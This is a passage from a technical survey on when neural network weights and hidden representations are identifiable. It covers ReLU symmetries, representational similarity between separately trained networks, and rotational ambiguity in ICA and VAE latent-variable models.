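ReLU fails this condition. Applying ReLU a second time changes nothing, so ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(x) is always zero, although no affine symmetry removes either unit. ReLU networks also have no poles from which to identify the weights. A ReLU unit can be detected only by the kink it puts in the function where it switches on or off. If a unit is active on the whole region of interest, it contributes a linear function there, and other units can often supply part of that function instead.

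The absolute value shows what can happen. For every x between −10 and 10,

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10.

Both networks have two hidden units. The second formula works because ReLU(x + 10) equals x + 10 on this interval, which leaves 2·ReLU(x) − x. The formula also relies on the identity ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x) − x, which lets one reverse a unit's direction if something else supplies the missing linear term.

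| Input x | Hidden activities in ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | Hidden activities in 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0, 2) | (0, 8) | 2 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 13) | 3 |

Reordering and rescaling units cannot turn one of these networks into the other, because neither operation changes the inputs on which a unit is active. Each unit in the first network is inactive on half of the interval, while the unit ReLU(x + 10) is active on all of it except the end point. Replacing both 10s with any larger number gives another network for the same function on the interval.

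The two networks disagree outside the interval. At x = −20, the first gives 20 and the second gives 10. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020) showed that, for almost all choices of weights in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the network's function on the whole input space determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. In a deep network, however, restricted regions are unavoidable because the second hidden layer receives only nonnegative numbers. A second-layer unit whose weights and bias are all positive is therefore active for every network input.

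### When ReLU weights are identifiable

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every ReLU architecture with at least two units in the input layer and in each hidden layer has some choices of weights that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. These choices include an open set, so small enough changes to weights in that set keep them identifiable. "Most" in the title refers to architectures. The theorem does not establish that most choices of weights are identifiable, and the volume of the identifiable set is still unknown in general.

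The proof uses the folds in the function's graph. With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches on along a straight line. A second-layer unit switches on along a line that bends where it crosses a first-layer line, because the slopes of the signals it receives change there. So when two folds cross and one bends, the one that bends comes from the later layer. Rolnick and Kording (2020) used this geometry to reconstruct a network layer by layer, assuming that folds from neighbouring layers cross and that later layers don't hide them.

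Their argument showed uniqueness only among networks that satisfy the same geometric assumptions. In the same year, Phuong and Lampert proved uniqueness among generic weights (those without accidental alignments or cancellations) for networks whose layers never get wider. Grillo and Montúfar drop the condition on widths and prove uniqueness among all weights. They construct networks whose folds cross visibly, then show that any generic network with the same function must have the same crossings. Nongeneric weights produce a lower-dimensional set of functions, so excluding those functions still leaves an open set.

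Without genericity, the function may not even determine which layer a fold comes from. Grillo and Montúfar give the example min{0, max{x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂}}, whose folds are three rays from a single point. For each ray, they find a network in which that ray comes from the first layer and the other two from the second.

One might hope that, as with tanh, removing redundant units would be enough. It isn't. For networks with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer and at least four in the last hidden layer, Grillo and Montúfar find an open set of weights where the network has no removable unit but is not identifiable. Two units in the last hidden layer are always active, so together they contribute a linear map VW, where W contains their incoming weights and V their outgoing weights. For any invertible 2×2 matrix M close to the identity,

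(VM⁻¹)(MW) = VW.

The matrix M mixes the two units' activities without affecting the output. Two of its four free entries correspond to rescaling the units, which leaves a two-dimensional family of solutions that differ by more than scale.

No smaller network can compute all the functions in this construction. They form a set with two dimensions fewer than the set of all functions the architecture can compute, and removing even one unit from the architecture lowers the dimension of that larger set by at least three.

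### Symmetries hidden between layers

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe another freedom, which appears only when a network has two hidden layers. Take a first layer with activities h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), followed by the unit

ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 1).

This second-layer unit is active only when x₁ is greater than 1, so the kink of h₁ at x₁ = 0 has no effect on the output. We can move the kink to ½ by replacing h₁ with ReLU(x₁ − ½) and changing the second-layer bias from −1 to −½. The two changes cancel where the second-layer unit was active, and the unit stays at zero elsewhere. The kink can be at any point up to x₁ = 1. The same is true of a network with several second-layer units if each has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, negative weights from all the others and a negative bias.

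If the first hidden layer has at least two units and is no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner and colleagues can classify all generic weights by the signs in the second layer. The weights are not identifiable exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is never active.
- Some second-layer unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always active.
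- All second-layer units have positive weights from one particular first-layer unit, and all their other weights and biases are negative.

This also gives an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether two sets of generic weights compute the same function. The test uses only signs, and every pattern of signs takes up the same volume in a ball of weights centred on zero, so we can calculate how often the test succeeds. About 53 per cent of the weights in the ball are identifiable when each hidden layer has two units, and about 99 per cent when each has ten. Training doesn't choose weights uniformly from a ball, so these percentages may not apply to trained networks.

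A deeper network can fail to be identifiable even when each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a three-layer example. The first layer restricts the signals that reach the third, so a unit may not show a kink that it would show on a wider range of signals.

Networks with polynomial activations behave more regularly. With σ(z) = zʳ, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by λ multiplies its activity by λʳ, so reordering and rescaling are again unavoidable. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, show that uniqueness for a deep polynomial network can be established by checking pairs of neighbouring layers. If the degree r is high enough, generic weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling. Grillo and Montúfar note that if one generic set of weights is identifiable in a polynomial architecture,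 all generic sets are. But polynomial networks of any fixed depth are not universal approximators.

### What a finite sample can fix

With a finite sample of inputs, we can test whether the outputs determine a ReLU network's weights locally, meaning that any nearby weights with the same outputs on the sample are a rescaling of the originals. The test uses the rank of a matrix of derivatives, with one row for each output on the sample and one column for each weight or bias. This rank is the number of independent ways small weight changes can affect those outputs.

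Each hidden unit can be rescaled in one direction without changing the network's output, so the rank cannot exceed the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. If the rank reaches this limit and no sample input lies exactly on a kink, the sample determines the weights locally. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) develops tests of this kind using matrix rank calculations and backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's derivatives.

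For example, the network a·ReLU(wx + b) + c has four adjustable numbers and one hidden unit, so the limit is 3. Let a = w = 1 and b = c = 0. The inputs −1, 1 and 2 give a matrix of rank 3, which passes the test. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 give rank 2, because the unit is active on all of them. Raising b slightly and lowering c by the same amount leaves all three outputs unchanged. The rank stays at 2 until a negative input is added, however many positive inputs there are.

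Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture covered by their theorem reaches the highest possible rank for some weights and some sample. A network with two inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and one output has 20 weights and biases and five hidden units. Its highest possible rank is therefore 20 − 5 = 15, and a sample needs at least 15 inputs to reach it. Reaching this rank does not rule out a completely different solution further away.

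### When nearly equal functions have distant weights

The uniqueness theorems assume that two functions are equal, but approximation and training only make them close. Applying the theorems to approximate solutions would require inverse stability, which means that when two functions are close, any weights that produce one are close to some weights that produce the other. The low, steep spike that Petersen and colleagues constructed is a counterexample, because its values are close to zero but its slope is not.

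Requiring the slopes to be close as well doesn't solve the problem. Elbrächter, Berner and Grohs (2019), in *How Degenerate Is the Parametrization of Neural Networks with the ReLU Activation Function?*, construct counterexamples from units that point in opposite directions. With two inputs, take three weight vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

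Consider three vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ that add up to zero, and a network with six hidden units that adds the three terms ReLU(uᵢ·x) and subtracts the three terms ReLU(−uᵢ·x). Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the network's output is (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)·x, which is zero for every x.

Consider the function 0.001·ReLU(x₂). On the unit disc, its values and slopes are within 0.001 of zero, and a single unit can compute it. It has a fold along the horizontal axis, and a unit's fold is perpendicular to its weight vector, so any network that computes this function must have a unit with a vertical weight vector. None of the six vectors is vertical, and making one vertical means moving it by at least 0.5. Replacing 0.001 with a millionth brings the function closer to zero, but a vector still has to move by at least 0.5.

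Elbrächter and colleagues recover stability for networks with one hidden layer and no biases by restricting the weights:

- Each unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length, which removes the freedom to rescale.
- No two units have parallel incoming weight vectors.
- All incoming weight vectors lie on the same side of a fixed plane through the origin, so no two are opposite.

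Under these restrictions, each fold belongs to exactly one unit. If the slopes of two such functions differ by at most δ everywhere, the change in slope across any fold can differ by at most 2δ. A fold with a slope change greater than 2δ in one function must therefore have a counterpart on the same line in the other. Smaller folds may have no counterpart, but a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights have equal length produces a slope change of 2δ when that length is only √(2δ). The two networks' weights therefore differ by at most a constant times √δ. Elbrächter and colleagues also show that restricted networks can still learn any function that unrestricted networks can.

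This bound depends on slopes, but the universal approximation theorem and the usual training losses control only values. A small training error therefore doesn't imply that the weights are close to those of the target network, even if that network is identifiable.

### Networks without the reordering symmetry

Another approach is to design the network so that its units are not interchangeable. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) do this in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. In one design, they fix some weights at constant values, in a different pattern for each unit, and train the rest. In another, they replace the usual activation, which applies the same function to every unit, with one that mixes the units through a fixed matrix.

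Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. Suppose one copy of the absolute-value network has incoming weights 1 and −1, and another has them in the opposite order. Both compute |x|, but averaging them sets both incoming weights to 0, so the resulting network always outputs 0. If we fix the first unit's incoming weight at 1 in both copies, the second unit's must be negative in both, and the weights no longer cancel when averaged.

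Lim and colleagues trained pairs of networks independently and measured the loss along the straight line between their weights. For ordinary networks, the loss usually rises along this line unless the units of one network are first reordered to match the other's. Their asymmetric networks could keep the loss low without any reordering. They also found that Bayesian neural networks, which estimate a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set, trained faster and more effectively when they were asymmetric. Two solutions with low loss along the line between them are in the same low-loss region, but their weights and hidden activities can still differ.

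## Why one function allows many internal representations

People who interpret a network usually care less about its weights than its hidden activities h(x). They want to know, for example, whether the activities still contain information about the background of a photograph, or which inputs get similar hidden vectors. Reordering the hidden units doesn't affect either of these properties, but some other changes to the network affect both while leaving every output the same.

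### Which properties follow from the function

Under Sevetlidis's criterion, a property of the representation follows from the function exactly when all admissible pairs (h, c) that compute the function share it. This is because if they all share the property, one can check it in any of them, but if they differ, knowing the function isn't enough to tell which value is right.

A single counterexample is therefore enough to defeat a claim, and one can build many by appending a coordinate q(x) that the readout ignores. Several common claims about representations fail in this way:

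- Suppose someone claims that a network has compressed its input. If q(x) is a copy of the input, the representation has lost nothing.
- Suppose the claim is that the representation is invariant to reflection, so that an image and its mirror image get the same hidden vector. If q(x) is the brightness of the left half of the image, the two vectors differ.
- Suppose the claim is that a bird classifier has discarded the background, which is a nuisance variable (one that varies in the data but is irrelevant to the task). If q(x) encodes the background, the information is still there.
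- Suppose the claim is that a probe can't read some attribute from the hidden activities. If q(x) is that attribute, the probe reads it perfectly.

What we can infer about h from f depends on which pairs of h and readout we allow. Suppose we require the readout to be one-to-one on the hidden vectors that occur. Two inputs then share a hidden vector exactly when they share an output, so h is invariant to reflection if and only if f is. This is a strong requirement for a classifier, because any two photographs with the same class scores would need the same hidden vector. Alternatively, we can allow many pairs and add a rule that selects one for each function, or measure the hidden activities directly.

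Sevetlidis ran the construction on a network that detects smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Appending any one of 39 other labelled attributes let a linear probe read that attribute perfectly, without changing any output. Appending a random number did not help the probe. The construction guarantees the perfect scores, as Sevetlidis acknowledges, so the probes' scores before anything was appended are more informative. A probe already had a 97.7 per cent chance of ranking a random bald face above a random face that was not bald, and the equivalent figure for glasses was 97.3 per cent. Detecting smiles hardly requires either attribute, although the network had started from weights trained on general photographs, which may explain some of this.

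### Equal accuracy on Waterbirds

Sevetlidis also compared networks that nobody had modified by hand. The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land, and the task is to name the type of bird. Every network started from the same pretrained image model, ResNet-18, and had a linear readout. Sevetlidis trained ten networks in the ordinary way and ten under each of several constraints:

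- a bottleneck, which forces the representation through a narrow layer;
- a variational bottleneck, which penalises the information that the representation carries about the input;
- a penalty on changes in the representation when the image is transformed;
- a contrastive objective, which draws together the representations of birds of the same type.

For each constrained run, Sevetlidis selected the settings whose validation accuracy and loss were closest to those of the ordinary run with the same random seed. The tolerances were one percentage point for accuracy and 0.05 for loss.

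| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy of background probe (%) | Effective rank | Accuracy on worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 | 88.7 | 35.7 | 59.0 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3 | 82.1 | 1.9 | 55.2 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8 | 85.5 | 1.8 | 54.5 |
| Transformation penalty | 89.0 | 89.3 | 20.8 | 63.1 |
| Contrastive | 88.8 | 89.3 | 18.7 | 60.0 |

The effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the hidden activities vary, ranged from about 2 to about 36 among networks whose test accuracies differed by little more than a percentage point. Yet even with an effective rank of 2, a representation let the probe identify the background 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An adversarial objective, which trains the network to hide the background from a second model, lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

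These networks have similar accuracy but don't compute the same function. Accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that a network classifies least accurately, varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8 to 12 points. The Waterbirds results therefore show only that accuracy doesn't determine the representation. The appended coordinate supports a stronger conclusion, because it changes the representation while keeping the function exactly the same.

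### Mixing the units of a linear network

Representations can also change without any extra coordinates. In a linear network, f(x) = W₂W₁x, the readout can undo not only a rotation of the hidden vector h = W₁x but multiplication by any invertible matrix M:

f(x) = W₂h = (W₂M⁻¹)(Mh).

Take a network with two inputs that copies them into two hidden units and adds them, so that f(x) = x₁ + x₂. Its responses to the inputs A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1) are 1, 1 and 2. Now apply two different matrices to the hidden layer:

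R = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6] and M = [2, 1; 1, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. R is a rotation and M is not.

| Hidden layer | h(A) | h(B) | h(C) | Readout weights | A·B | A·C | B·C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplied by R | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 1.4) | (−0.2, 1.4) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplied by M | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (0, 1) | 3 | 8 | 5 |

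The last three columns give the dot products of the hidden vectors. In the original network, the first unit responds to A and not to B. After the rotation, it responds positively to A and negatively to B, and the second unit's responses also change, but every dot product stays the same. Multiplying by M changes both units' responses and all the dot products. The hidden vectors for A and B, which were orthogonal in the original network, now point in nearly the same direction. The first unit's readout weight is also now zero, so the unit no longer affects the output.

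If the columns of H are the hidden vectors, their similarity matrix is Q = HᵀH. Multiplying the hidden layer by M changes this matrix to HᵀMᵀMH, which equals Q for every H only if MᵀM = I, meaning that M is a rotation.

### Penalties that tie the representation to the function

Since M can be any invertible matrix, a linear network's function barely constrains its similarity matrix. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much of this freedom remains under different rules for choosing the weights. They consider all the weights that minimize squared error on the training data and distinguish four classes of solution. In the table, X is the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

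| Class of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Similarity matrix on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |

The least-squares rule determines what the network does with inputs unlike any in the training data. It can't determine the representation, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every M. The two rules at the bottom of the table penalise W₁ and W₂ separately. For the adding network, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² is 4 both in the original version and after the rotation, but 8 after multiplication by M.

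The smallest possible value is 2√2, or about 2.83, which requires the hidden vector to be 0.84·(x₁ + x₂)·r and the readout to be 1.19·r, where r is a vector of length 1. A and B then have the same hidden vector, and C has one twice as long, just as the outputs are 1, 1 and 2. The network no longer represents the difference between A and B, which does not affect its output. Since r can point in any direction, the representation is unique only up to rotation. The similarity matrix is unique because the penalised problem is convex when written in terms of similarities instead of weights.

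Braun and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a task in which a network receives random vectors representing items and learns where each item belongs in a hierarchy of categories. They found a general solution whose hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. In the solutions with minimum representation norm, items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar hidden vectors. In those with minimum weight norm, the similarities reflect both the hierarchy and accidental similarities between the input vectors. So two penalties that each give a unique answer may give different answers.

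Robustness to noise in the weights could explain why a network would end up in one of the unique classes. An error in a readout weight matters in proportion to the activity it multiplies, and an error in an incoming weight matters in proportion to the readout weight that follows it. With suitably scaled noise, the extra loss is proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², so the most robust networks are exactly those with minimum representation norm. A system with unreliable connections, such as a brain, would therefore benefit from using a representation that the task determines. Performance on new data doesn't favor either unique class, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to input noise doesn't either, because this noise adds a term proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss and so selects the whole least-squares class. The analysis doesn't establish that training finds a representation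 that the task determines, because it covers the set of solutions and not how training reaches them.

The classes also affect the results of comparisons between networks. A common test measures how well a linear map predicts one network's activities from another's. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, the score depended more on which classes the two networks came from than on whether they computed the same function. Predictions from a general or least-squares solution were good even across different functions, because such solutions tend to keep information about the input that is irrelevant to the task.

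They then tried a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They optimised it further until its activities on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Every predicted label in the training set stayed the same, but the exact outputs changed. Changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding unused units or rescaling existing ones, could also produce a similarity matrix that the task doesn't determine. As in the linear theory, noise in the weights harmed these altered networks more than the originals. It did less harm to networks with duplicated units than to the other altered networks, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

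### How extra width adds freedom

A ReLU layer doesn't allow arbitrary mixing, but its representation can vary in other ways if it has more units than it needs. Theiss and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of weight symmetries affects the hidden activities through only three operations and their inverses: adding a unit's activity to the representation, duplicating it and rescaling it.

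In the absolute-value network, the hidden vectors for the inputs 3 and −2 are (3, 0) and (0, 2), which are orthogonal. Adding the unit ReLU(x + 10) with a readout weight of zero changes them to (3, 0, 13) and (0, 2, 8). The cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.95, but the network still computes |x|. Each unit adds its own term to the similarity matrix, so a unit with large enough activities can dominate the matrix without affecting the output.

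Neuroscientists often correlate a network's similarity matrix with one from brain recordings made with the same stimuli. For ReLU networks that are equivalent under these symmetries, Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible correlations widens with every additional unit until it reaches a limit that depends on the stimuli and the brain data but not on the function. With a small number of high-dimensional inputs, such as a hundred photographs, the correlation can typically be arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For a hundred stimuli, 4,949 units more than the minimum are enough. A high correlation with brain data is therefore compatible with any function such a network can compute.

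This also weakens a popular explanation for why large models seem to develop similar representations, which is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks trained on many hard tasks must converge. Theiss and colleagues reply that in practice people use larger networks for harder tasks, and the added width can allow as many representations as the harder task rules out.

Penalising the squares of all the weights and biases restores uniqueness here too. A unit with a readout weight of zero adds to the penalty without affecting the function, so the penalty removes it. Each remaining unit contributes to the similarity matrix in proportion to its contribution to the function. For the absolute value, the penalty selects the original representation, with ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and no third unit. Roughly, the result requires that the units that produce the function's kinks can also produce its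 linear part, and that there is only one way to divide the function between units that face in opposite directions. All six XOR solutions meet these conditions. But the proof compares only networks related by the listed symmetries, and Theiss and colleagues don't claim that these include every network with the same function.

### When the hidden layers of two networks must agree

Despite all this freedom, separately trained networks often have similar representations. Nelson and colleagues prove that they must, if their outputs agree and their readouts don't distort distances much. They call a readout c bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L if

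‖u − v‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖c(u) − c(v)‖ ≤ (1 + L)·‖u − v‖.

This must hold for hidden vectors u and v that are close together. A small change in the hidden vector then causes only a small change in the output, and a small change in the output can come only from a small change in the hidden vector. Under this condition, the hidden layers of two networks with the same outputs differ by a rotation and a shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The error is 0 when L is 0, but the bound grows quickly, since the square root is 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1.

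The proof combines two maps. The first takes an input's hidden vector in the first network to the output, and the second inverts the second network's readout to take that output to the input's hidden vector there. Neither map changes small distances much, so the combined map doesn't either. To extend this to large distances, Nelson and colleagues assume that the hidden vectors fill a convex region, which lets them add up the small distances along the segment between any two vectors. By a known theorem, a map that nearly preserves all distances is close to a rigid motion.

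The condition excludes the earlier constructions because changing an appended coordinate moves the hidden vector but not the output, which violates the left-hand inequality. It also excludes the original adding network, where A and B have different hidden vectors but the same output. The theorem and the counterexamples are therefore compatible. Sevetlidis, Braun and Theiss describe all the representations that a function allows, and Nelson and colleagues describe those that remain when the readout must keep nearly all the information in the hidden layer.

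The bi-Lipschitz requirement suits autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct their input from a hidden representation. Nelson and colleagues also apply the theorem to classifiers, where the requirement is harder to satisfy. A readout that turns 512 activities into two class scores can be bi-Lipschitz only if the hidden vectors lie on a surface of at most two dimensions.

Nelson and colleagues tested the theorem on pairs of small autoencoders for handwritten digits. The networks used layers that preserve lengths and an activation that multiplies negative numbers by a fixed factor α instead of setting them to zero. A decoder with three layers has a constant of at most 1/α³, so they could control the constant by changing α. The closer the constant was to 1, the better the two networks' hidden layers matched after the best rotation.

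They also compared pairs of larger models, with the two models in each pair trained independently on the same data. The table gives the average mismatch left after the best transformation of each kind, as a percentage of the representation's diameter. The rotations here could include a change of overall scale.

| Pair of models | Best reordering | Best rotation | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
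| Pythia-160M, a language model | 21.9 | 15.0 | 13.1 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 38.2 | 20.6 | 17.5 |

Rotation removes much of the mismatch that remains after reordering, so part of the difference between runs is a change of axes. But the remaining mismatch is still large, at 15 to 20 per cent of the diameter, and a general linear map doesn't reduce it much further. These comparisons also don't test the theorem's premise. Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the difficulty of checking the bi-Lipschitz condition, though they point out that several common training techniques push networks towards it.

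### Outputs that are only nearly equal

The theorem, like Roeder and colleagues' result on linear identifiability, also assumes that both networks produce exactly the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal outputs may not be enough. They study the same models as Roeder and colleagues, with probabilities proportional to exp(h(x)·g(y)), and measure the difference between two models' outputs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that standard classifier training reduces.

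Suppose a model with two hidden units places four classes around a circle, with cat to the east, dog north, ship west and truck south. Each class has an answer vector g(y) of length 10 in its direction, and each image has a hidden vector of length 1 in the direction of its class. A second model is identical except that dog and ship are swapped. Both models assign a cat image a 99.99 per cent probability of being a cat. They differ only in the probabilities of the unlikely answers, with "dog" at about 5 in 100,000 in the first model and about 2 in a billion in the second. The divergence between their output distributions is tiny, and it shrinks to zero as the answer vectors get longer. Yet no linear map turns one representation into the other, because dog and truck are opposite each other in the first model and at right angles in the second.

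Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Some performed about equally well but had quite dissimilar representations. They define another distance between models, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary, which also gives weight to unlikely answers. They prove that models close in this distance do have similar representations, up to a linear map. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer in this distance and had more similar representations. So although a wider network can represent a function in more ways, training may produce less variety.

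### Earlier experiments on individual neurons

Two networks' representations can agree up to rotation without their individual neurons matching. In 2023, Brown and colleagues tested whether the neurons of separately trained image classifiers can be matched one to one. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 at a range of widths, the widest 32 times the narrowest, and measured the correlation between neurons after the best reordering. The correlation hardly changed with width, and for all but the narrowest networks it was lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones.

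Many different bases suit a nonlinear network, but unlike in a linear network, not every basis works. To test whether any basis would do, Brown and colleagues took a trained network with 92 per cent accuracy, applied a random rotation to one layer just before its activation, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. They repeated this layer by layer. The later layers could not make up for the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

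They also copied the first two blocks of one trained network into another, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. The neurons in the later layers then matched those of the first network much better, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. In these architectures each block adds its output to the vector it receives, which may be how the coordinates of the first blocks carry over to the later ones.

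## Rotational symmetry in models of hidden causes

The networks discussed so far map an input to an output, whereas a latent-variable model generates observations from hidden causes. It draws a vector of latent variables z from an assumed distribution, the prior, and a map f, usually a neural network, turns z into an observation x = f(z), sometimes with added noise. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains such a map, the decoder, together with an encoder that estimates z from x. The goal is usually to recover the true latents from the distribution of x alone, not just to get the same estimates in every training run.

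### Why a Gaussian hides rotations

The density of a standard Gaussian is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. If R is a rotation, then z′ = Rz has the same distribution as z. If we also replace f with f′(z′) = f(Rᵀz′), then f′(z′) = f(z) for every draw, so the new model produces the same observations with the same frequencies. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to show that VAEs with a Gaussian prior are not identifiable. Holding the decoder's architecture fixed doesn't usually remove the ambiguity, because the first layer can absorb Rᵀ into its weights.

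If an object's horizontal and vertical positions u₁ and u₂ are independent standard Gaussians, a model that uses (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2 as the hidden causes fits the images equally well, and we can't tell which pair is right by collecting more images.

Psychologists have the same problem in factor analysis, which explains people's answers to a questionnaire by a few hidden traits. Each answer depends on a weighted sum of the traits, and the weights are called loadings. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*, note that a change in the loadings can offset any invertible linear change of the traits, so a model with K traits needs at least K² constraints, or 25 for the "Big Five" personality traits. Requiring the traits to be uncorrelated with unit variance supplies 15, and the other 10 correspond to rotations. Researchers often supply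 these 10 by fixing some loadings at zero, based on a hypothesis about the questions rather than on the answers. For example, they may assume that answers to a question about sociability do not depend on neuroticism. With a suitable pattern of zeros, only the order and signs of the traits remain ambiguous.

### Linear independent component analysis

Rotations are easier to detect when the latents are not Gaussian. If z is uniform on the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. The rotated coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because when the first is at its maximum of √2, the second must be 0.

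Linear independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference to recover independent latents from x = Az, where A is an unknown invertible matrix. It first applies a linear map that makes the data uncorrelated with unit variance, which leaves only a rotation unknown. It then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates independent. One way to find it is to measure excess kurtosis, a statistic based on fourth powers that is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. Along a direction at angle θ to a side of the square, the excess kurtosis is

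−1.2·(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

Two independent uniform latents with equal variance fill a square. The excess kurtosis of their projection is −1.2 along the sides of the square and −0.6 along the diagonals, so the directions with the lowest values are those of the original latents. For two independent Gaussian latents, it is 0 in every direction.

Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that linear ICA can recover the latents if at most one is Gaussian. By a theorem of Darmois and Skitovich, if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. A rotation that mixes latents while keeping them independent can therefore mix only Gaussian ones, and it needs at least two. With at most one Gaussian latent, the only remaining ambiguities are the order and signs of the latents, which for two latents correspond to the symmetries of the square.

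### Nonlinear maps bring the problem back

If f can be any smooth invertible map, uniform latents have a hidden rotation too. Let z be uniform on the square where both coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and transform it as follows:

1. Replace each coordinate with the standard Gaussian value of the same rank, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28.
2. Replace the two resulting numbers with their sum and difference, each divided by √2.
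3. Convert each coordinate back to a uniform one by reversing step 1.

The first step produces a standard Gaussian, the second leaves its distribution unchanged, and the third gives a uniform distribution on the original square. The point (0.9, 0.5) goes to (0.82, 0.82), and the point (0.9, 0.9) goes to (0.97, 0.5). Changing only the second latent therefore changes both new coordinates. A flexible f can undo the transformation, so we can't determine from the data which pair of latents is the true one.

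Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA is not identifiable in general. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for disentanglement, the goal of giving each latent its own coordinate. For any two or more independent latents with a density, infinitely many one-to-one maps leave their joint distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. They conclude that disentanglement without labels needs assumptions about both the model and the data. The model's assumptions select one solution, and that solution must be the right one for the data.

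They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six VAE variants designed for disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably predict which runs scored well.

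The impossibility theorem covers arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have. So some model might naturally converge on the true latents, but the experiments suggest that these six methods don't do so reliably.

### What the latents and the maps both allow

These cases follow a general rule that Wu (2026) credits to Xi and Bloem-Reddy in *Beyond ICA*. When all the allowed maps are one-to-one, a transformation T of the latents remains ambiguous if the transformed latents still have an allowed distribution and the compensating map, f(T⁻¹(z)), is also allowed.

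| Assumed latents | Allowed maps | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | Invertible linear maps | Rotations |
| Independent with unit variance, at most one Gaussian | Invertible linear maps | Reorderings and sign changes |
| Independent | All smooth invertible maps | Nonlinear mixtures of the latents |
| Independent, none Gaussian | Maps that preserve small distances | Reorderings and sign changes |

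One can therefore remove the rotational ambiguity by restricting the latents, for example to nonnegative values, or the maps, for example to gradients of convex functions. The alternative is to use evidence other than the distribution of x.

### Labels that change the latents

Khemakhem and colleagues add an observed variable u, such as a class label or a time segment. Their model, the identifiable VAE (iVAE), assumes the latents are independent given u but their distributions change with u.

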